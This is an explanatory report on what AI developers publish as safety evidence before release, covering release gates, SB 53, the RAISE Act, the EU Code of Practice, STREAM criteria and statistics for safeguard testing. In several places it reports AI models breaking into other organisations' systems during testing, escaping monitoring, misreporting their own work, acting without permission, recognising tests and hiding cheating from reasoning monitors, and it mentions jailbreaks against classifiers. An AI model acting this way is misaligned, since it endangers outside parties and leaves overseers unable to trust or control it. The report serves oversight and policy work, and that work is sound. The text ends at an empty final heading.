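# Safety evidence before an AI release: what developers should publish, and what to do when the file is incomplete

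## How an AI release is decided and what the safety documents are for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Before a company makes such a model available to people outside it, which is called external deployment, someone has to decide whether the evidence of its safety is good enough. This decision point is called a release gate, and the evidence file is everything the developer submits or publishes to support the decision. An authority makes this decision for drugs and nuclear reactors, but for frontier AI the developer mostly makes it. The company that trains the model therefore also tests it, writes the file and judges whether the evidence is good enough. The public tends to hear about the decision on release day. By then the company has made at least two earlier decisions, to train the model and to use it internally.

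### From training to release

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. The company's executives decide when to begin. They have no Heron to test yet, so their documents cover matters such as how earlier models behaved and how well the company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 for such reasons. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a higher standard of security and of alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend) and denied that any incident had prompted the delay.

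After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Testers can now work with saved copies of the model, so the file starts to include results about Heron itself, and a bad result can stop the work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If the model has "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, safeguards are also required during development. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its coming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. According to Help Net Security's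 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

Heron's developer then deploys it internally. Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, often before any release. The model's access can be wide. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's account of its own practice, lists the broader internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure among the things that employees can open to a model at this stage.

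Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that companies had become more open about external releases in recent years, but that far less was known about how they decide on internal use. Some of the researchers they cite suspect that these decisions may largely lack formal governance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on the review that comes before internal deployment, and one of the models it covers has no public name, only "Model 2". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those of any model it has analysed in public. These risks are misalignment in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. The 30 days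 run from the company's own determination, not from the first day of use, so a model could be in use for quite a while before outsiders read about it.

Internal use of a model can affect people outside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described two OpenAI incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, that involved models the public never had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the situation to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers. Internal use may also compromise safety evidence. Models now write much of the code that companies use to build and test the next model, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a misaligned system in wide use inside an AI company might manipulate the evidence that people later use to assess its successors.

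External deployment comes last. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues look for flaws in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for deployment relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models pose anyway. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives an internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board a role in reviewing and overseeing such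 decisions. In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to open internal models and systems to four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can report on what they are given access to, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model. According to Mathur, Amodei proposes giving regulators the legal power to block commercial releases, and also internal training or deployment, where they judge the risk unacceptable.

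### Four kinds of document

A developer's published safety framework is meant to set out in advance which capabilities require which safeguards, and what the company will do if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that existed by December 2025. All twelve companies described deployment safeguards, nine set conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight for halting development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks also served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

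A company decides how far its own safety framework binds it. The first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. The ninth version, from July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anyone who judges a release file against a framework therefore needs to know which version applied on the day of release.

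The system card, also called a model card, reports one model's tests, risks and safeguards so that people outside the company can see what the developer found. Developers normally publish it with the model. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have adopted such documentation unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically examine how people might misuse a system.

A risk report is for judging how much danger remains across a developer's models after safeguards, and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months instead of one per release. The idea grew out of a difficulty in testing Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore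 published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Because risk reports follow their own schedule, someone reading on release day may find a new system card beside a risk report several months old. Anthropic promises a new analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose main risks it has already analysed publicly.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It sets out the steps between the test results and the conclusion so that critics can challenge them. The treatment of misalignment in Anthropic's August report is structured much like a safety case. It rests on eight numbered claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it lists ways the argument could fail, for instance if models recognise that they are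 being tested more often than Anthropic believes. The documents therefore overlap, and one can contain another. Ziosi and colleagues are wary of relying too much on safety cases. Engineers developed them for mature technical systems, and they work less well where the risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. Even an argument that covers every known hazard cannot rule out unknown ones, and a well-made case may make readers overconfident.

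### Publishing, checking and judging

A company that writes all four documents may not need anyone's approval to release an AI system. That depends on the procedure around the documents, and discussions of AI regulation often treat three different procedures as one.

A duty to publish requires a developer to make certain information public, but the developer can then release the model without anyone's permission. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to write and follow a safety framework and publish it on its website. Pressure on the developer comes from readers, who may be customers, journalists, researchers or a public prosecutor, and often comes after the model is released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended starting with publication duties and pairing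 them with independent verification of developers' safety claims, partly because the industry disclosed so little.

In a completeness check, an official first compares the file with a list of what a review needs. If something is missing, the authority can decline to begin the review, which is called a refusal to file. The official does not judge whether the model is dangerous. The check only works if someone can write the list, and that is harder than it sounds for frontier AI. Anthropic maintains that the field moves too fast to specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It prefers to ask developers for a strong argument, but concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may then be very different from another's.

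A merits review judges whether the evidence shows that the product is acceptable. Reviewers can reject a complete file because the results are alarming or the reasoning is poor. Anthropic's plan for outside review of its risk reports combines parts of a completeness check and a merits review, since reviewers are to comment on both whether a report has enough information and how rigorous its analysis is. They publish their comments but cannot stop a deployment.

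Heron can illustrate how much the procedures differ. Suppose that its file contains sound cybersecurity tests, an alignment assessment and a description of the safeguards, but no test of whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, because the developer ran out of time. According to METR, Anthropic ran such tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet: uplift trials, which examine how much access to a model helps novices, and tests of how well the model could automate work on acquiring pathogens.

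If the only rule is a duty to publish, the developer posts the system card with the gap in it and releases Heron the same day. Some reader will probably notice the gap, but the developer may still have fully complied with the law if the law requires it to describe the tests it ran but doesn't require any particular tests.

If an authority runs a completeness check and Heron's file lacks a required biology test, an official sends the file back without anyone having read the cybersecurity results. The refusal is therefore not evidence of how dangerous Heron is. The developer runs the test and applies again. The check takes the authority little work, but it doesn't assess the quality of the tests, so a worthless biology trial with three volunteers might well pass.

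In a merits review, experts read the whole file and look for evidence that could replace the missing trial. They find none, and reject the application because they cannot tell whether Heron would help a novice build a weapon. They might have approved it if the developer had shown by other means that Heron knows very little biology, which is evidence that an official checking the file against a list could not consider.

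Besides refusal and rejection, an authority that must approve releases can use staged or conditional approval. Under staged approval, the authority widens permission as evidence arrives. Heron might go first to a few hundred vetted users, with its biology answers blocked, until the trial is done, so few people would be exposed before the result is known. Under conditional approval, Heron goes on general sale at once and the developer must complete the trial by a fixed date. Everyone is exposed in the meantime, and much depends on whether the authority would really withdraw a popular product if the developer missed the deadline.

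### What 2026 made pressing

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, according to KTVU. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the attorney general claims the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Harm of this kind happens during testing, so a safety file first published on release day comes too late to prevent it. Calls for binding gates have increased since these incidents.

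Anyone who designs such a gate has to settle three questions:

- What should a developer publish about a model's safety, and what should it show only to a reviewer?
- Do developers submit better evidence when they know the requirements beforehand, or do they merely learn to fill in the form?
- When a file is incomplete, does refusing to review it protect the public better than a staged or conditional release would, once the cost of delay counts too?

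## What the law requires before release

California and the European Union require some of these safety documents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. None of the three requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The US federal government tests some models before release, but only if their developers volunteer. China requires providers of many public AI services to register them.

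### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the act, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The act places some duties on every developer of such a model and further duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

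Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new model. A smaller developer's report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company, but it doesn't have to include test results. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. Developers can publish this information in a system card instead of a separate report.

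The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A developer could therefore comply while leaving out everything it knows about, for example, the model's effect on suicidal users.

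The report is due only when a developer deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to others for use. Giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation doesn't count, and neither does internal use, however extensive. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries, because the Act exempts them from the state's public records law.

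Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and comply with it. The duty to comply makes the framework's commitments legally binding, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for employees of AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A developer can still change those commitments. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so for up to a month the public framework may include commitments the developer has already dropped.

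Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The Act doesn't require anyone in government to read the full version during that time.

The Act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer does not violate the Act if an honest, reasonable prediction about a model turns out to be wrong.

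A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they must publish a transparency report but face no civil penalty under the Act if they don't.

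### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law largely follows California's. Kodama and Chen identify two main differences: New York requires more detailed frameworks from developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office said the maximum fines were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general would seek these fines in court, and, as in California, they would come after the release.

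The requirement for detail may matter more than the larger fines. If a framework names its tests and thresholds, an enforcer can compare them with what the company did. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

### The EU's Model Report

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can grant a waiver. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which could be months before the model is ready for release.

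The Act states the duties in broad terms. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its Safety and Security chapter, while Meta refused and must show by other means that it complies. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information from the AI Office, because the office knows less about how they work.

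In Commitment 7 of that chapter, signatories promise to write a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. It contains:

- a description of the model, including its capabilities, training, expected uses and versions, and how the developer intends it to behave;
- the reasons for proceeding, meaning why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it has left, what could invalidate that judgement and how it reached the decision;
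- the risk assessment itself, with evaluation results, sample inputs and outputs from the tests, and the safeguards in place;
- reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation if no outside evaluator took part;
- any way in which the model changes the wider risk landscape, for example through a new design that makes capable models cheaper to train.

This is far more than California requires, but most of it goes to the AI Office. The public gets only a summary, and only when publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may leave sensitive commercial information out of the summary but can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it.

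The AI Office should have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. Commitment 7 allows the report to be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must cover the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape. The test results, the account of the safeguards and the outside evaluators' reports can follow later. On release day the AI Office may therefore have the developer's argument that the model is safe enough but not the evidence for it, and a popular model could be widely used for up to three weeks before that evidence arrives.

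The extra time is only for finishing the report, since signatories must complete the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. The Code also calls for independent evaluators, unless the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. A developer that follows this advice should have most of the results by release day, so the extra time is probably most useful to companies that finish testing at the last minute.

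Signatories must also keep the report up to date. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and revise a report when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. They must send the AI Office any new version within five business days.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers, including for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, but it must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.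 In California, the same company would risk $1 million per violation, which might not be enough to make it delay a profitable release by a week.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document at release | Transparency report; large developers add risk summaries | Similar to California | Model Report, from signatories |
| Main reader | The public | The public | The AI Office |
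| Deadline | On or before deployment | Similar to California | By market release; up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
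| Approval needed before release | No | No | No, but the Commission can later restrict or recall the model |

### What happens when a test is missing

Heron is the imaginary model whose file had no test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and each law would treat it differently. In California, the outcome depends on what its developer promised. If the developer's framework commits it to a trial with novices before every release, releasing Heron without one breaks the law, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework only promises to assess biological risk by suitable methods, the developer could perhaps comply by giving Heron a multiple-choice virology exam and publishing a two-sentence summary, because the Act doesn't prescribe any particular test or set a minimum length for a summary.

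Precise promises are therefore riskier for a company than vague ones. The ban on false statements also discourages disclosure, because a company that says little in public has less to get wrong. The required summaries counter this, since a large developer can't avoid liability by publishing nothing. But they only show that an assessment took place and what the developer concluded, which isn't enough for a reader to judge whether the assessment was any good.

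The EU Code requires signatories to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, whatever they promise in their own frameworks. Heron's developer would breach the Code if it had no adequate evidence on biological risks, but it could still release the model that day. The AI Office would then have to notice the gap, ask for more information and, if the answers were poor, use its powers over a model that people were already using.

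Enforcement is fairly easy when a developer's report has a visible gap. A report that looks complete but misdescribes the tests is harder to catch, and California would probably need someone inside the company to speak up. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks from retaliation if they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Outside watchdogs can complain publicly but can't sue for the penalty.

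In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). No court will settle such a dispute unless the Attorney General brings a case.

### Why the July break-in fell outside SB 53

The break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test for the law, because SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone about it. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack below the reporting threshold.

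The threshold is high because of how the Act defines a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies again. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt, provided that the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) leaves out this last category, describing the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. Few break-ins are likely to meet the Act's definition. In the EU, by contrast, the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, with five days to report them.

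In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI wanted to define as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover an attack on Hugging Face but not one on the developer's own systems, although an agent that takes over its developer's infrastructure may be an equally serious warning.

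In September, Newsom went further and told state agencies to recommend ways to require outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of their frameworks, an emergency shutdown mechanism and reports on a range of loss-of-control incidents. He also signed several technology bills that month, including one on AI auditing, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*. Illinois has also legislated on AI auditing. California published its recommendations on 18 November. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported that they included safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. The recommendations will need legislation to take effect.

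### California's suit against OpenAI

Two days earlier, on 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. It was the first suit by any state over the AI cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

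The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state uses it to challenge OpenAI's public statements about safety. OpenAI repeatedly said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in research environments secure enough to contain them, and the state alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public. The state says OpenAI broke its own internal policies, removed protections from experimental models, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

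The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said. A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value. The claim therefore covers dangerous work on models the company never released, for which no transparency report is due.

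SB 53 also prohibits misleading safety statements, and its maximum penalty per violation is much higher than the $2,500 the state is seeking from each defendant. But under SB 53 the state would have to show that the statements concerned catastrophic risk or OpenAI's compliance with its framework, and OpenAI could argue that it made them reasonably and in good faith. The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 doesn't. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Such an order could affect how OpenAI prepares its next model, while a fine for a missing document would not change its testing.

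The complaint also shows how little the state can learn after an incident if the company won't cooperate. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even the figure of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents is OpenAI's own count, as IBTimes UK notes, and isn't a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In a statement to the Associated Press, reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. No court has ruled on the state's allegations that OpenAI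 broke the law.

If the state wins its claim over the misleading statements, developers will have to treat a sentence about secure testing in a blog post or system card as something they may need to prove in court. Some would probably check their claims more carefully, and others might make fewer of them. The summaries required by SB 53 limit how much a large developer can withhold about a model it releases, but the Act doesn't require a public report on the experiments that come before release.

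## Building the evidence file

A developer can cover every topic the law lists and still leave readers unable to judge whether its conclusions are right. A good evidence file lets a sceptic check them. For each conclusion, the sceptic should be able to find the evidence, see how the developer obtained it and work out what result would have changed the decision. For a frontier model, that takes ten items:

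| Item | Claim it supports | Least detail that makes it checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The results apply to the model on release | Which version took each test, which safeguards were on, and how it differs from the released one |
| Threat models and thresholds | The developer looked for the dangers that matter | Who might do what harm with which capability, and what score would change the decision |
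| Dangerous-capability tests | The model can or can't do a dangerous task | Number and type of questions, an example, the scoring, a human comparison, and how hard the testers tried |
| Safeguard tests | Safeguards stop people from using a dangerous capability | Attempts and successes, and the attackers' skill, time and access |
| The model's own conduct | The model doesn't deceive people or exceed its instructions | How often it misbehaved, under what conditions, and how often it recognised a test |
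| Incidents | The developer found and fixed known failures | What happened, who noticed, how long that took, and the result of a retest |
| Internal deployment | The company's own use is under control | Tasks, autonomy, human review and monitoring |
| Outside assessments | Independent people examined the claims | What the assessors could see, for how long, and what they couldn't assess |
| Tests not run | The file has no hidden gaps | Each missing test, the reason, and any substitute evidence |
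| Release reasoning | The evidence justifies this release | The steps from results to decision, any disagreements, and what would reverse it |

### STREAM as a model of detail

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write that model reports often leave out basic facts about how the developer ran its tests, and they set out a reporting standard to fix this. STREAM covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, in which a model is scored on a fixed set of questions or tasks. It has 28 criteria, refined with comments from 23 outside experts. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point for each it partially meets, and nothing otherwise.

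The information has to be in the model report itself, because readers who have to assemble the evidence from a dozen documents could easily miss something. If a developer uses a published test and leaves out how human experts scored on it, the report loses credit, even though anyone could look up the scores in the original paper.

The extra work is probably modest. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Developers also have much of the material already. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three model reports with STREAM, says that several developers share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

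STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for a badly designed test by describing it well enough for readers to see the flaws, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Because STREAM grades each reported test separately, a report with one thoroughly described test could also score better than a report with ten hurried descriptions, even if the second developer had looked for far more dangers.

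### Which model, and which danger

Developers test saved copies of a model during training, so a published score may come from an earlier, often less capable copy than the one customers use. STREAM requires a report to identify which copies the developer tested and to state whether any of them was identical to the released model. If the developer tested only earlier copies, full credit also requires an estimate of how much their capabilities differ from the final version's. One sample answer, for an invented model named Apex 2.7, gives the date and time of two copies and confirms that the second is the released version.

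The report must also state which safeguards were on. A model that refuses dangerous questions will do badly on a test made up of them, but the low score doesn't show what someone could get out of the model with a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. Developers therefore also test copies that don't refuse. Those tests can also understate a model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than copies without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages a model's abilities. Developers can catch either problem by testing the model both with and without safeguards.

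A threat model describes who might cause harm with an AI system, how they would do it, and which of the system's capabilities would let them succeed. STREAM's sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. It assumes that laboratory technique is a major obstacle for such people. Readers can see why the developer tested whether the AI system could troubleshoot experiments, and they can object if they think the main obstacle is something else, such as obtaining the materials.

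A threshold is the result that would change the developer's assessment. In STREAM's example, novices score about 60 percent, and the developer registers in advance that a lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has them, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. An easy test can therefore help rule out a capability but only weakly support its presence. The date of the threshold matters because a developer that has already seen the score can choose a threshold the model passes.

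Even with a threshold fixed in advance, a short test may not show whether a model's ability is above or below it. Suppose a model gets 28 of 48 questions right, or 58 percent, and this is below the threshold. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 72 percent, so the model's real ability could easily be above the threshold. For this reason, STREAM recommends reporting the number of questions and a measure of uncertainty.

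Thresholds only help with dangers the developer has chosen to track. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It put other dangers, including models that undermine safeguards or deliberately underperform on tests, in a research category for which it was still developing threat models. A file that followed that version could have covered biology well and still had no threshold for a model that undermines its safeguards.

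### Dangerous-capability tests

A low score can mean that the model lacks a capability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Efforts to bring out a capability, called elicitation, include writing better prompts, giving the model software tools, letting it try many times and training it further on similar tasks. Someone who badly wants a weapon may do all of these for months, so a low score after one afternoon of simple prompting is weak evidence of safety. STREAM therefore requires developers to describe their elicitation methods and to give results under different test conditions. If the score rises from 40 to 55 percent once the model has a search tool, readers have reason to ask whether a better tool would raise it further.

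If experts mark the answers, the report should state their qualifications, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. If another AI model does the marking, the report should name it and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own model family and gave them higher marks.

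Readers also need a human score for comparison. Some reports claim that a model performs above the human average without making clear whether the humans were virologists or first-year students, which matters a great deal.

Improving a test can make its results harder to check. To evaluate its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory protocols, with open-ended ones. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can make a test more valuable. But scores on the new version aren't comparable with scores on the old one, and outsiders can't understand what changed unless the developer documents it well.

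### How many safeguard tests are enough

Suppose that Heron's developer sends it 100 dangerous requests and Heron refuses every one. It would be tempting to report that the safeguards always work. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

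(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

After 100 tests without a failure, the developer can claim only that Heron probably fails less than 3 percent of the time. If the true failure rate were 2 percent, 100 tests would still produce no failures about one time in eight.

Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. A claim that Heron fails less than once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one of the 3,000 fails, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 630, and the developer would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the original claim. Even at a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a million such requests would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers.

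These numbers assume that each trial adds new information. Suppose the developer reaches 3,000 trials by sending 30 different requests 100 times each. If Heron nearly always gives the same response to the same request, the developer effectively has about 30 trials, and the upper bound is closer to 10 percent than to 0.1 percent. Readers can't tell this from a file that gives only the total number of trials.

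The calculation also assumes that the test requests are representative of those the model will receive after release. This doesn't hold for attackers, who change the wording after every refusal, learn from what nearly worked and share successful jailbreaks. If Heron fails on one phrasing in 1,000, an attacker who tries 3,000 random phrasings has about a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. The attacker can then reuse the phrasing that worked, so the average failure rate over all phrasings no longer matters.

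A safeguard test should therefore also measure how much effort it takes to break the safeguards. The developer can report how many skilled people tried, how long they spent, what they knew about the system and what they got out of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers attack non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several weaknesses that even thousands of fixed questions might not have revealed, including universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

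### The model's own conduct

Models can also cause harm that no user asked for. Evidence of such behavior helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it had become more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

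OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Such a comparison is useful because nobody yet knows what rate of deception is acceptable, but a clear drop in the rate is easy to recognise. It is less useful if the predecessor's rate was already high, so a file should give the actual rates for both models and the test conditions.

The results are much weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only in tests could pass 3,000 of them, and another 3,000 wouldn't help because they would have the same flaw. OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Recognition doesn't prove deception, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But a file that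 reports good conduct without a recognition rate omits information that could undermine the result.

Developers can also examine a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts. Cheating is easier to detect when the model writes down its intention to cheat. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI advises against letting automated graders see this reasoning during training. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out and continue to cheat, and a clean chain of thought would no longer be good evidence. Developers should therefore state in the file whether training put any pressure on the model's reasoning.

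### Incidents and internal use

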